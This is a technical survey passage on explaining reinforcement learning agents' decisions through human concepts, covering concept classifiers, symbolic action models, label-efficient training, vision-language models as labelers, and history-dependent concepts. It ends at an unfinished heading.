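# Mapping an Agent's States and Histories to Human Concepts to Explain Its Decisions

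## Why an agent's own terms do not explain its decisions to a user

Concept-based explanation is a family of methods for explaining an artificial agent's decisions in words its user already knows. These agents make long sequences of decisions, such as when planning a robot's route or playing a video game they learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning). An agent may represent its task as pixels, bytes of memory or neural network activations, while the user thinks about the same task in terms of keys, ladders and doors. To connect the two, the methods usually train a detector for each of the user's words, then use the detectors' output to show why one course of action was better than another. They draw on explainable reinforcement learning and on automated planning, a field that describes actions by explicit rules.

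### A jump over a skull

A standard example comes from Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that researchers often use to test learning agents. On the first screen, the player's character, Panama Joe, starts on the highest platform and has to reach a key on the left. *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni et al., 2020) considers an agent whose plan is for Joe to go down to the lowest level, jump over a skull and continue to the key. A user who does not know the rules might ask why Joe did not walk left. If the agent runs its model of the game forward from that moment with the action "left", Joe dies. But the model represents the game as bytes of memory, none of which is labeled "skull", so a printout of the bytes that changed would not explain to the user why Joe died.

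A *state* is a complete description of the agent's task at one moment, in whatever form the system uses, which here is the content of the game's memory. An *action* is a move available to the agent, such as left or jump. A transition function T gives the next state, T(s, a) = s′, or a failure symbol ⊥ if the action is impossible or fatal. A *policy* gives an action for every state, whereas a *plan* is a fixed sequence of actions from the start to a goal. Following either one produces a *trajectory*, a sequence of states and actions. Sreedharan and colleagues mostly assume that each action has one certain outcome. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sets out the general form, in which T gives a probability for each possible next state.

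Some agents never receive the full state. For example, a household robot's camera shows the kitchen but not the hall. Such an agent receives *observations*, each of which holds partial information about the state. Its *observation history* consists of the observations it has received and the actions it has taken so far.

On the user's side, a *concept* is a fact the user has a word for, such as "holding the key" or "the skull is on the left", that is true or false at a given moment. The *vocabulary* is the set of concepts available for explanations to that user. For each concept the system needs a *concept classifier*, a learned function that takes a state and returns 1 if the concept holds and 0 if it does not. If C stands for the vocabulary, then

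C(s) = { c in C : c(s) = 1 }

is the set of concepts true in state s. Just before the jump, C(s) might be {skull-on-left, on-lowest-platform}. Any explanation in the user's terms has to work from this short list. Two states with the same C(s) are identical as far as the vocabulary goes, even if the agent treats them quite differently.

### Actions as rules

To understand a decision, the user needs to know how the facts bear on the agent's actions, as well as which facts are true. Researchers describe this with the *symbolic model* from planning, which gives each action's preconditions, effects and cost in terms of true-or-false propositions. A *precondition* is a proposition that must be true before the action can be executed. The effects are the propositions that the action makes true or false, and the cost is a number that is added up over the plan. These models are usually written in the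 Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which dates from 1998.

In this form, the one-line answer about the skull is that move-left failed because its precondition skull-not-on-left was false. When an alternative would work but has a high cost, the explanation cites that cost. To illustrate this, Sreedharan and colleagues add an attack action to the game, so the user can also ask why Joe did not attack the skull. The answer is that attacking with skull-on-left true costs at least 500, while the agent's whole plan costs 20.

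What a precondition must include depends on how much of the game it has to cover. In *Leveraging PDDL to Make Inscrutable Agents Interpretable*, Sreedharan and Kambhampati give the precondition for moving left as "not next to skull or has sword", because Joe survives the skull if he has a sword. He cannot get a sword on the first screen, so "not next to skull" is enough for that screen.

The other game is Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box across a grid to a target cell. Sreedharan and colleagues use a variant, Sokoban-switch, with one box and one target. Four actions move the player up, down, left or right into an empty cell. Four more push the box in one of those directions and move the player into the cell the box leaves. One cell is a switch. The first visit to it turns the switch on, and a later visit turns it off. The cell is green while the switch is off and pink while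 it is on, so a single picture of the grid shows whether the switch is on.

The switch governs pushing, and it does so differently in the two versions of the game. In the precondition version, pushing the box with the switch off ends the episode at a cost of 100. In the cost version the push succeeds either way, but it costs 10 with the switch off and 1 with it on. Suppose that cells 3, 4 and 5 lie in a row, that none of them is the switch, and that "clear" means free of boxes and walls. One push in the precondition version then looks like this:

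```
push-right, from cell 3
  preconditions:  agent-in-3, box-in-4, clear-5, switch-on
  becomes true:   agent-in-4, box-in-5, clear-4
  becomes false:  agent-in-3, box-in-4, clear-5
  cost:           1
```

In the cost version, switch-on determines the action's cost instead of being a precondition. The action costs 1 if switch-on is true and 10 otherwise. Classical planning models give each action the same cost in every state. Sreedharan and colleagues let the cost depend on the state because costs in reinforcement learning tasks often do.

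### The case for a shared vocabulary

Sreedharan and Kambhampati use the term *vocabulary mismatch* for the problem that a system reasons about a task in terms its user may not understand. Translating the agent's model into symbols does not solve this problem by itself. Some programs can derive a symbolic model from raw transitions and invent the propositions it uses, but many different sets of propositions fit the same transitions, and a user would understand a proposition called p17 no better than a byte. Sreedharan and Kambhampati therefore want people to supply at least part of the vocabulary.

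Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021), in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, turn this into a general argument about AI systems. They take no position on whether a machine needs symbols to think, and address only whether it needs them to deal with people. Without shared symbols, they argue, either people must learn to read the machine's internal representations, or both parties must exchange raw signals such as images, videos, motion trajectories and highlighted regions of a picture. They consider having people adapt to the machine a poor way to design our own future, and they reject relying on raw signals alone because of the mental load of interpreting them. They conclude that a system, whatever it uses internally, should maintain an interface in symbols its users already understand. People could also give the system advice through this interface, and pictures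 and videos would remain available alongside it.

Much of the argument here depends on the claim about mental load, which Kambhampati and colleagues support mainly by suggesting that such a load may have led humans to evolve language. A user watching a replay also has to guess a general rule from one case. This is rather easy for the skull, since somebody who sees Joe die on contact will probably draw the right conclusion. The attack action is harder, because the replay would show Joe getting past the skull unharmed without revealing that the action has a cost of 500, let alone that the skull's position makes the cost so high.

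The evidence against relying on saliency maps is better. A saliency map is a heat map laid over the agent's input image, often made by blurring a patch of the image and coloring that patch by how much the network's output changes. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about Atari agents from 11 papers that used such maps as evidence. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behavior, and only three came with any further experiment.

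Atrey and colleagues then tested some typical claims by changing the game itself. In Breakout, where a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks, the map highlights the area around a gap in the wall, and people often take this to mean that the agent has learned to aim at such gaps. If so, the bright patch should follow the gap when the bricks shift sideways. Instead, it faded when the bricks moved left and grew stronger when they moved right. In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as bright on the map as the player's figure. Changing the score hurt the agent's play to varying degrees, but the maps stayed much the same.

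These were two games and agents of one design, so other maps may do better. The underlying difficulty looks general, though. One patch of pixels can stand for many concepts: a bright skull might mean that the skull is dangerous, or only that it marks the place to jump. The viewer has to supply the word, and nothing in the map will correct a wrong one. (In Sreedharan and colleagues' own user study, players also finished Sokoban-switch faster with concept-based explanations than with saliency maps.)

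### Do human concepts hold a learning system back?

Many researchers in reinforcement learning are wary of human concepts, and the history of AI supports their caution. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) reviews seventy years of AI research and finds the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers build their own understanding of a domain into a system, which helps at first. Then progress levels off, and general methods that put more computation into search and learning overtake the system.

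Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, apply the same idea to reasoning in language. They think human language is highly unlikely to be the best medium for computation, and they expect agents to discover better ones by learning from experience. An agent that learns to reason from people also learns their errors. If it had learned from people 5,000 years ago, they write, it might have approached a physical problem in terms of animism. They concede that moving away from human modes of thinking may make AI systems harder to interpret.

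Sreedharan and Kambhampati respond by using the vocabulary only for explanations. The agent still plans or learns over bytes, or whatever representation works best, and the concept classifiers are separate from it. A poor vocabulary therefore produces poor explanations but does not affect how the agent plays.

This seems to answer Sutton's objection, but the resulting explanation may not describe how the agent reached its decision. Sreedharan and Kambhampati adopt a distinction between a preference account, which shows why one decision is better than another, and a process account, which describes how the system arrived at its decision. A separate vocabulary suits preference accounts well. "Moving left fails next to the skull" can be true in the agent's model of the game even if the policy would have jumped at that spot with no skull there.

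Many language models already write out their intermediate reasoning in human words. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, fine-tuned four small models on question answering with four kinds of reasoning text. They also asked 100 people, 25 for each kind, to rate how well they could follow it. Training on raw reasoning from DeepSeek R1 gave the most accurate results for three of the four models, but people rated that reasoning the hardest to follow. Step-by-step traces from a simple algorithm, all of them correct, were rated the easiest to follow but were among the worst for training. Summaries and after-the-fact explanations of the R1 text were rated in between.

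R1's reasoning is long-winded, which may partly explain the dislike, and the test covered only questions about events that overlap in time. Even so, the result suggests that a system's internal text does not explain its decisions to a user just because it is written in human words. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should produce explanations separately. The position paper *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) goes further and recommends training the intermediate text for accuracy alone, even if it stops looking like language.

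### From labels to an explanation

A *post-hoc explanation* is an explanation built after the fact for an agent that was not designed to reason in the user's concepts. A *concept bottleneck policy* first predicts the concepts and then chooses the action from those predictions. This ties the decision to the concepts but limits the agent to what those concepts can express.

Few researchers have used post-hoc methods that build a readable model of the task from concepts to explain a particular sequence of actions. Saulières's survey of more than 250 papers lists only two that explain sequences through a substitute model of this kind, including *Bridging the Gap*.

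The user names a concept, such as skull-on-left, and labels some states where it is true and some where it is false. To do this, the user must be able to see the states in some form, typically the game screen. A learning algorithm then fits a classifier to these examples, though the classifier itself may read memory bytes instead of the screen. The fitted classifier is the concept's *grounding*, the link between its name and the states in which it counts as true.

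The system next builds as much of the symbolic model as the question requires. The user's question contains a *foil*, the alternative action or plan that the user expected, which here is walking left. The system samples states close to those in the agent's plan and in the foil, tries the action "left" in the agent's own model, and records which concepts hold wherever the action succeeds. A concept that is present in all of those states and absent where the foil failed is a candidate precondition. One such precondition is enough to answer the question, so the system does not need to model the rest of the game's rules. It then tells the user, in the user's own vocabulary, that Joe could not move left because the skull was on his left. If no candidate survives the sampling, the vocabulary lacks a concept that the explanation needs, and the system has to ask the user for more.

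## Learning to detect a concept in a single state

To build a concept classifier, developers choose who names the concept, where the examples come from, what input the classifier takes and how to measure its errors. Sreedharan and colleagues made these choices for Montezuma's Revenge and two kinds of Sokoban.

### Collecting the words

For Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers chose the concepts themselves, ten for each of the two screens they used. For Sokoban, they collected concepts from players, all graduate students unfamiliar with the research. One group played the version of Sokoban-switch where the switch changes the cost of pushing. The other played Sokoban-cell, where pushing the box from certain pink cells costs 10 instead of 1. The survey explained what a concept is with three examples from Pac-Man. The players then tried the game on a web page and listed the concepts that seemed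 relevant to four of its actions.

Six players of Sokoban-switch produced 25 different concepts, and seven players of Sokoban-cell produced 38. The researchers reached these counts by merging descriptions that seemed to mean the same thing, skipping entries that described a strategy instead of a fact about the state, and removing two concepts from each list because they could not make sense of them. They then set aside concepts that rarely or never came up in play, which left 18 for Sokoban-switch and 32 for Sokoban-cell. Many of the listed concepts still overlapped, and some described the same thing in different words, so a list of 32 concepts can hold less information than 32 concepts that don't overlap.

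Because these lists are pooled, a word that one player offered may mean nothing to another. Sreedharan and colleagues accept this because asking one person for every concept could be taxing. They suggest building a shared database of common concepts for each kind of task, as other researchers have done for medical images. That would save a lot of work, but it would fix one meaning of each word for everybody.

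### From words to labeled states

The next step is to find examples. For Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers picked a random state from the agent's plan, let the game continue with random actions, and repeated this thousands of times. The examples therefore came from the part of the game the explanations would cover. A script then read the game's memory and marked the states where each concept held. This gave about 600 positive examples for most concepts and twice as many negative ones.

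For Sokoban, the researchers turned each player's description into a separate script and ran the game for 1,000 episodes. They found an average of 216 positive examples per concept in Sokoban-switch and 178 in Sokoban-cell. They used all the other sampled states as negative examples.

Scripts are fast and can run indefinitely, but someone has to decide exactly what a word means before writing one, and with a real user this is the hard part. A player might use the Sokoban concept "above the switch" for the cell directly above the switch, for any higher cell in the same column, or for the whole upper part of the grid. The script can use only one of these meanings, and Sreedharan and colleagues do not report asking the players whether it was the right one.

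A concept definition that differs from the user's can spoil an explanation even if the classifier works perfectly. Suppose a script counts "skull on the left" as true only when the skull is close enough to touch, while a user might also count a skull at the far end of the platform. If the system tells this user that Joe cannot move left when the skull is on his left, the user will soon see Joe move left toward a distant skull.

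When a script labels the states, the test measures how well the classifier agrees with the script rather than with a person. To measure agreement with a person, researchers could have that person label a new set of states and compare those labels with the classifier's. It would also help to show the person some states twice to see how consistently they apply the concept, since the classifier is unlikely to agree with their labels more often than they do themselves.

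### Choosing an input and training the classifier

A classifier can take as input memory bytes, a picture of the state, or the activations inside the agent's own neural network. Bytes work well for Atari games because they contain the exact, complete state. For Montezuma's Revenge, Sreedharan and colleagues used AdaBoost, an algorithm that combines many weak rules into a weighted vote. A weak rule might only check whether one byte is above a certain value. AdaBoost adds the rules one at a time, each time giving more weight to the examples that the earlier rules got wrong.

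For Sokoban they used pictures and a convolutional neural network, which slides small learned filters across an image to pick up local patterns. The network had four convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers. A picture is enough only if it shows the fact in question. The switch changes color, so a picture shows its state, but a single picture cannot show how fast something is moving.

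The researchers trained each classifier on 70% of its examples and tested it on the rest. Average test accuracy was 99.72% for Montezuma's Revenge, 99.46% for Sokoban-switch and 99.34% for Sokoban-cell. The least accurate Montezuma classifier reached 98.57%.

Accuracy has to be judged against how common the concept is in the test set. In the Montezuma data, a third of the examples were positive, so a classifier that always answered "no" would have scored about 67%, and 99.72% is well above that baseline. The Sokoban data had no fixed ratio of positive to negative examples. If, hypothetically, 200 out of 10,000 sampled states were positive, always answering "no" would score 98%. Two error rates would be more informative: how often the classifier misses a concept that is present, and how often it reports one that is absent.

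The mix of states also changes once the classifier is in use. Among the states that Sreedharan and colleagues sampled around their Montezuma plans, the rarest concept was true in 0.05% of states and the most common in about 21%. If a classifier never missed a concept but falsely detected it in 0.3% of the states where it was absent, then in 100,000 states it would detect the rarest concept correctly 50 times and falsely about 300 times, so about six out of seven detections would be wrong. For the most common concept, only about one detection in ninety would be wrong. Partly for this reason, the researchers required a confidence above 0.55 before counting a concept as present on the first screen.

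### Getting by with fewer labels

If a person has to do the labeling, the number of labels matters a great deal. Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024), in *LICORICE*, looked for a way to reduce it. They worked with concept bottleneck policies. With g for the part that predicts the concepts and f for the part that chooses the action, such a policy is

π(s) = f(g(s))

An earlier method called CPM trains both functions together and needs the correct concepts for every state the agent visits during training, which means millions of labels. LICORICE instead works with a fixed budget of labels, each of which fully describes one state. In DoorKey, a small grid game where the agent must use a key to open a door, a label consists of 12 facts. Some of these, such as the column the key is in, have several possible values, so the 12 facts would become 46 if written as true-or-false concepts.

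With DoorKey's budget of 300 labels, the algorithm runs in two rounds of 150. Each round goes as follows:

1. The current policy plays the game, and the algorithm keeps each visited state with a probability of 10% until it has 1,500 of them.
2. It trains five separate concept classifiers on the labels collected so far.
3. It asks for labels on the 20 states where the five classifiers disagree most, then goes back to step 2 until it has used up the round's 150 labels.
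4. It continues training g on the labels from all rounds.
5. It freezes g and trains f by ordinary reinforcement learning, which produces the policy for the next round.

The algorithm keeps only some of the states in step 1 because neighboring moments in a game look almost the same, and labeling both would waste effort. It alternates between learning concepts and learning actions because an agent early in training sees only part of the game. An agent that has not yet learned to use the key will rarely reach a state with an open door, so a classifier that got all its labels at the start would have few examples of open doors.

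For a concept with a fixed set of values, the disagreement in step 3 is

α(s) = 1 − max over c of (1/N) Σᵢ [gᵢ(s) = c]

Here N is the number of classifiers, gᵢ(s) is the answer of classifier i, and the bracket equals 1 if that answer is c and 0 otherwise. The formula gives the share of classifiers that did not vote for the most popular answer. If three of the five classify a door as open and two as closed, α is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. If all five agree, it is 0. For a concept measured on a continuous scale, such as an angle, the algorithm uses the variance of the predictions around their mean μ(s):

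α(s) = (1/(N − 1)) Σᵢ (gᵢ(s) − μ(s))²

High disagreement picks out states that the existing labels do not settle. It cannot find a mistake that all five classifiers share.

Ye and colleagues tested the method on five games. The other four were an image-based version of CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole; DynamicObstacles, another grid game; and the Atari games Boxing and Pong.

| Game | Labels, LICORICE | Labels, CPM | Concept error, LICORICE | Concept error, CPM |
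|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 4 million | 0.02 (squared error) | 0.01 (squared error) |
| DoorKey | 300 | 4 million | 5% | 0% |
| DynamicObstacles | 300 | 1 million | 0% | 0% |
| Boxing | 3,000 | 15 million | 5% | 0% |
| Pong | 5,000 | 10 million | 24% | 0% |

In all five games, LICORICE's agents earned at least 99% of the reward of an agent that was given the true concepts. The choice of states to label makes a large difference. In DoorKey, when 300 labels came from random moments of play, 27% of the concept values were wrong and the agent earned 89% of the reward. When all 300 came from the first states the algorithm encountered, 46% were wrong.

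The Pong results matter most for explanation because they show that a high reward is no evidence that an agent's concepts are correct. With only 1,000 labels, the agent earned 99% of the possible reward even though 65% of its concept values were wrong. The scoring was strict, since a concept in Pong can have hundreds of values and near misses counted as errors. But f learns from whatever g produces, so it can play well even when those predictions are slightly off or consistently wrong. Developers therefore have to measure concept accuracy separately.

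Ye and colleagues also removed one part of the method at a time in every game except Pong. In DoorKey, the concept error rose from 5% to 20% without the thinning and to 16% without the choice by disagreement. Using one round instead of two raised it to 9% and left the reward unchanged, but in CartPole a single round cut the reward to 53%. Results in Boxing were just as good without the thinning. In DynamicObstacles, the reward fell to 58% without the choice by disagreement, but this is weak evidence about labeling because the reward varied greatly over the five runs and the concept error still rounded to zero.

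The concept labels in these experiments were taken from the games' source code or memory, not provided by people. Ye and colleagues treat this source as a stand-in for a perfect human labeler. A person would have to label 3,600 separate facts in DoorKey and 35,000 in Pong, which at five seconds each would take five hours for DoorKey and about 49 for Pong. Choosing states by disagreement may also make labeling harder, because it favors borderline states, which people probably label least consistently.

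### Vision-language models as labelers

A vision-language model takes pictures and text as input and produces text, so it can answer questions about a game screen. Ye and colleagues tried replacing the perfect labeler with OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o. They gave it detailed instructions, which for DoorKey explained the coordinate system, what each shape stood for, and that an open door may disappear from the picture.

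GPT-4o got 13% of the concept values wrong in DynamicObstacles, 30% in DoorKey, 82% in Boxing and 88% in Pong. Boxing and Pong require positions on a scale of up to 210 pixels, and some of Pong's concepts require comparing several frames. But even on the simple question of whether the door in DoorKey was open, GPT-4o was wrong 38% of the time, where guessing would be wrong half the time. In CartPole, its squared error of 0.01 for the pole's angle corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.1 radians, on a scale that runs from −0.21 to 0.21.

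The classifiers trained on these labels were about as inaccurate as the labels, with error rates of 31% in DoorKey and 13% in DynamicObstacles. The agents still earned 83% and 88% of the possible reward in those two games, but less than 25% in the other three. Extra labels did not reliably help. In DoorKey, increasing the number of labels from 100 to 300 cut the classifier's error rate from 45% to 31%, but that matched GPT-4o's own error rate, and more labels cannot remove mistakes that the labeler makes consistently.

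In *ViPlan*, Merler, Dainese and colleagues (2025) tested newer models on a task where wrong answers have immediate consequences. They gave the models' answers to a symbolic planner, a program that searches for a plan using the preconditions and effects of actions. The planner uses predicates, which are concepts with slots for objects. Filling the slot in holding(x) with a bowl gives the concept holding(bowl), which a template turns into the question "Is the agent holding a bowl?"

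The vision-language model first answers such questions about the starting state. Before each action it checks the preconditions, and afterwards it checks the effects. If an answer differs from the planner's prediction, the model describes the state again from scratch and the planner makes a new plan.

The benchmark tests models in Blocksworld, where the task is to stack colored blocks, and in a simulated household with a robot. Merler and colleagues screened 21 open models and ran the full test on the best five. On average, planning from the models' answers solved 46% of the Blocksworld tasks but only 5% of the household tasks. When the same models chose the actions directly, they solved 9% of the Blocksworld tasks and 34% of the household tasks.

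One of the models, InternVL3.5 38B, apparently relied in the household on the text it received and on general knowledge about homes, so the 34% does not mean that the models interpreted the household images better when choosing actions. The model's success in the household stayed at 24% when a blank image replaced the picture, while its success in Blocksworld fell from 16% to 4%.

Accuracy on individual predicates explains much of the gap between the two settings. In Blocksworld, the open model InternVL3 78B was right at least 95% of the time on each of the five predicates at every level of difficulty when asked to reason first. The household results, without that request, were much worse:

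| Concept | InternVL3 78B, easiest tasks | GPT-5.2, easiest tasks | GPT-5.2, hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding | 89% | 86% | 98% |
| On top of | 77% | 84% | 94% |
| Inside | 82% | 67% | 88% |
| Next to | 59% | 52% | 73% |
| Reachable | 76% | 49% | 63% |
| Open | 38% | 59% | 53% |

"Holding" and "on top of" usually involve contact that a picture can show. "Next to" needs a cutoff distance, and "reachable" depends on the robot's arm as well as the scene. Whether a cabinet looks open depends on the camera's position, and Merler and colleagues attribute the household errors partly to ambiguous viewpoints.

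The 38% for "open" is lower than guessing would give if the two answers were equally common. This suggests that the errors come more from a systematic difference in what the model and the simulator label as open than from random visual mistakes. Part of the measured error may therefore arise, as with "above the switch", because the simulator's definition is only one of several reasonable ones. A more precise question might fix this, but a better model would not necessarily do so.

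Asking the models to reason step by step did not help consistently. The basic planner method's average success rose from 4% to 6% in the household but fell from 47% to 44% in Blocksworld. The researchers also found little difference between GPT-4.1 and the newer GPT-5.2. Later models may do better, and these numbers are not directly comparable with GPT-4o's in LICORICE because the scenes and questions are different. Still, "open" was difficult both in a simple drawn grid and in a realistic room.

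### When a word means something different in each game

A language model can also write down what a concept means instead of labeling pictures. *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for spatial relations in three Atari games. Its main example is "left of". In Kangaroo, being left of a ladder is useful only if the player is also on the same platform. In Seaquest, the player can be left of a diver at any depth. In Skiing, the relation depends on the player's position relative to the midpoint between two flags.

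The language model writes a short program for each relation. The program takes the horizontal and vertical distance between two objects and returns a number from 0 to 1 for how true the relation is. A small neural network then learns its own version of the relation while the agent plays, with the program as a guide. The positions come from the game's memory, so neither of them has to recognize anything in a picture. Training minimizes

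L = L_task + (1 − γt/T) · k · L_align

L_task is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss. L_align measures how far the network's outputs are from the program's on a 49-by-49 grid of relative positions. The constant k sets the strength of the guidance, t is the current training step and T is the total number of steps. If γ is 1, the guidance falls to zero by the end of training. Without guidance, the network could swap "left" and "right", and training on the reward alone might never correct the error.

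Shindo and colleagues first trained agents that acted only on logical rules, such as going right when left of a ladder, in simplified games without enemies. The average scores over three runs were:

| Source of the definitions | Kangaroo | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 3,683 | 983 |
| GPT-4o's program, unchanged | 1,112 | 783 |
| Claude's program, unchanged | 910 | 559 |
| Learned from reward alone | 1,280 | 953 |
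| GRAIL, guided by GPT-4o | 3,540 | 874 |
| GRAIL, guided by Claude | 3,625 | 981 |

Combining the programs with the reward clearly helped in Kangaroo, where neither was enough alone. In Seaquest, the reward alone came close to the expert. In Skiing, the differences between the versions were small.

These scores measure how useful the definitions are to the agent, but an explanation also needs definitions that match the user's. In Kangaroo, the agent reached more goals as its concepts became less like the language model's programs. In Skiing, the learned "left of the flag" came to mean left of the flag and somewhat ahead of it, which makes sense for steering downhill. A user told that the agent turned because it was "left of the flag" would probably take the phrase to mean something else.

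Some learned meanings were wrong. In Kangaroo, "left of the ladder" was sometimes true for a ladder on another platform. "On the ladder" was biased toward the top platform, probably because reaching the top earns a high reward. Shindo and colleagues say that such errors typically arise when the guidance is too weak. Stronger guidance would keep the concept closer to the language model's general definition, which might still differ from a particular user's.

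It was unclear which definitions were best even for playing the game. In the full version of Kangaroo, the agent completed 3.48 goals per episode with the expert's definitions and 0.79 with those from GRAIL with Claude, although GRAIL scored higher. In Seaquest, the expert's version scored highest but never rescued all six divers, while GRAIL with GPT-4o did so about once per episode.

### How small errors add up

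A description of a state combines many answers, and a description of a trajectory combines many states. If each answer is correct with probability p, and the errors are independent, the chance that all n concepts are correct in all T states is

P(all correct) = pⁿᵀ

Sokoban-switch has 18 concepts, and its classifiers were right 99.46% of the time on average. The chance that a whole state is described correctly is then 0.9946¹⁸, or about 91%. For a trajectory of ten states, which requires 180 answers, it is about 38%. An episode in ViPlan can require up to 120 answers, and the chance of getting them all right depends heavily on the last fraction of a percent:

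| Accuracy per answer | 18 answers all correct | 120 answers all correct |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | 0.2% |
| 99% | 83% | 30% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 89% |

Errors build up much sooner when predicates are less accurate. Suppose a robot can put a bowl in a cabinet only if it is holding the bowl, the cabinet is reachable and the cabinet is open. With GPT-5.2's accuracy on the hardest household tasks, the chance of judging all three correctly is 0.98 × 0.63 × 0.53, or about 33%. For two such actions in a row, it is about 11%.

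Real errors are not independent, because a classifier that misreads a certain corner of the grid will misread it every time, while a trajectory that avoids this corner may have no errors at all. Some errors don't matter, since many concepts have no bearing on the next action. But Merler and colleagues found that one wrong value can make a task fail. If the model wrongly labels a precondition false, the planner may report that no plan exists, and if it wrongly labels one true, the robot may keep trying an action that cannot work.

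Explaining why an action failed takes fewer concepts, but the system has to check them in every sampled state where the action succeeded. Under a strict rule, the system rejects the true precondition if its classifier misses it in even one of these states. If the classifier misses its concept 0.28% of the time, which is the average error rate for Montezuma's Revenge, the chance that the true precondition remains a candidate after 200 such states is 0.9972²⁰⁰, or 57%.

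Sreedharan and colleagues ran into this problem when some of their less accurate classifiers missed concepts that were present, which eliminated the correct precondition and left no candidates. Under the strict rule, they would have wrongly concluded that the vocabulary lacked the right word. They switched to a version that weighs each answer by the classifier's error rate on the test set, and it found the correct precondition in every case they tried. Because the test labels came from scripts, this correction accounts for the classifier's mistakes but not for a user who defines the word differently from the script.

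## Learning concepts that depend on what happened earlier

The concept classifiers described so far take a single state as input. That is enough to detect "holding the key" if the state includes the agent's inventory. But a user may also want to know whether a robot has already checked the kitchen or is going around in circles. These are *non-Markovian concepts* because they depend on the trajectory and can't be determined from the agent's current underlying state alone.

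A classifier for such a concept takes a *prefix*, which is the trajectory up to the present moment:

h_t = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_t)

A classifier for a concept that depends on earlier events takes the agent's history as input and, like a state classifier, returns 1 or 0. *Learning Symbolic Representations for Reinforcement Learning of Non-Markovian Behavior* (Christoffersen, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines propositions this way, such as "the agent has at some point reached the top right corner". Every set of histories defines a proposition, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of an episode, so a learner has to be restricted to a small family of propositions. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest learning classifiers over trajectories for their explanation system but did not test the idea.

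### Two trajectories that end in the same place

*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) uses a simple task set in a square room, with a key zone near the bottom and a treasure zone near the top. The treasure is worth nothing to an agent that has not visited the key zone. The state consists only of the agent's x and y coordinates, so a state classifier cannot tell whether the agent has already visited the key zone.

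Suppose one trajectory passes through the key zone at (0.5, 0.2) and ends in the treasure zone at (0.5, 0.8). Another goes up the left side of the room, misses the key and ends at the same point. A function of the state must give the same answer for both endpoints when asked whether the agent has touched the key, so it is wrong about one of them. More training data or a larger network would not help. If a share q of visits to this point come after the agent has touched the key, even the best state classifier misclassifies a share min(q, 1 − q) of those visits.

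What the state contains partly determines whether a concept depends on the past. If the switch cell in Sokoban-switch did not change color, a classifier given only pictures would have to determine whether the player had visited the cell an odd or even number of times.

A common fix is to also give the classifier the last few states, which works if the relevant event was recent. If the agent touched a key fifty steps ago, those states won't include that event.

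### How much of the trajectory a concept covers

The concept "has touched the key" depends on earlier states. If e(s) is a state classifier for touching the key, then c(h_t) = 1 exactly when e(s_i) = 1 for some i ≤ t. Once the concept becomes true, it stays true for the rest of the episode, even if the agent drops the key.

"Is circling" describes a stretch of behavior, so it can become true, stop being true and become true again. A classifier might look at the last 20 states and check whether the agent passed north, east, south and west of some object in that order. It is hard to decide when circling begins. Somebody watching the whole video will probably mark it as beginning at the start of the first lap, but after a quarter of a lap nobody could have known that the agent was circling. A classifier that receives only the states so far will always appear to detect circling late compared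 with such labels. The developers have to decide whether a label describes what was happening at that moment or what an observer could have known by then.

A concept can also cover a whole episode, such as "reached the goal without touching the skull". A trajectory that touches the skull has failed, but one that has neither touched it nor reached the goal is undecided. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari et al., 2026) uses three labels that fit this situation: a goal trace has succeeded, a dead-end trace can no longer succeed, and an incomplete trace has done neither. A classifier that only answers yes or no would have to answer no for both dead-end and incomplete traces.

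### One concept in three forms

Researchers have mainly used temporal logic formulas, finite automata and recurrent neural networks to classify prefixes. All three can express the concept "has touched the key".

The first two usually work on a *trace*, which replaces each state s with C(s), the set of concepts true in it. Linear temporal logic on finite traces (LTLf) adds operators for time to "and", "or" and "not". X φ means that φ holds at the next step, F φ that it holds now or at some later step, and G φ that it holds from now on. φ U ψ means that φ holds until ψ does, and that ψ eventually holds.

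A *deterministic finite automaton* is a machine with a fixed number of internal states. It starts in one of them and moves according to what it reads at each step, and some of its states count as accepting. A *recurrent network* carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from one step to the next. With touching-key as a state concept, the three versions are:

```
formula     F touching-key        (applied to the prefix so far)

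automaton   start in q0
            q0: go to q1 on touching-key, otherwise stay
            q1: always stay
            the concept is true in q1

recurrent   h starts at 0
            h becomes 1 if 0.4 ≤ x ≤ 0.6 and 0.1 ≤ y ≤ 0.3
            otherwise h keeps its value
            the concept is true when h = 1
```

The F in the formula means "at some point from the first state of the prefix onward". The prefix ends at the present, so the whole formula means "has touched the key by now". Early and colleagues wrote the recurrent rule by hand as the correct answer for their task, and a trained network only approximates it.

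Requiring events to happen in order, such as touching the key and then reaching the door, changes the formula to F(touching-key ∧ F at-door) and adds a third state to the automaton. Automata can represent every concept that LTLf formulas can, as well as some that no LTLf formula can. For example, when the Sokoban switch is shown without its color, an automaton needs only two states to track whether the number of visits is odd, but no LTLf formula can do this for trajectories of every length. A recurrent network can also track quantities, such as how full a battery is.

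| | Formula | Automaton | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Concepts true at each step | Concepts or other events at each step | Raw states and actions |
| Output | Yes or no for a prefix | An automaton state for each prefix | A number or probability for each prefix |
| Labels | Yes or no for whole traces | Outcomes of traces, or evidence about some prefixes | Labels for many trajectories, often thousands |
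| Common failures | Fits the labels with the wrong rule; needs a concept that is missing | One false event sends it to the wrong state | Gets the total right but the timing wrong; hard to read |

### Inferring a formula from labeled traces

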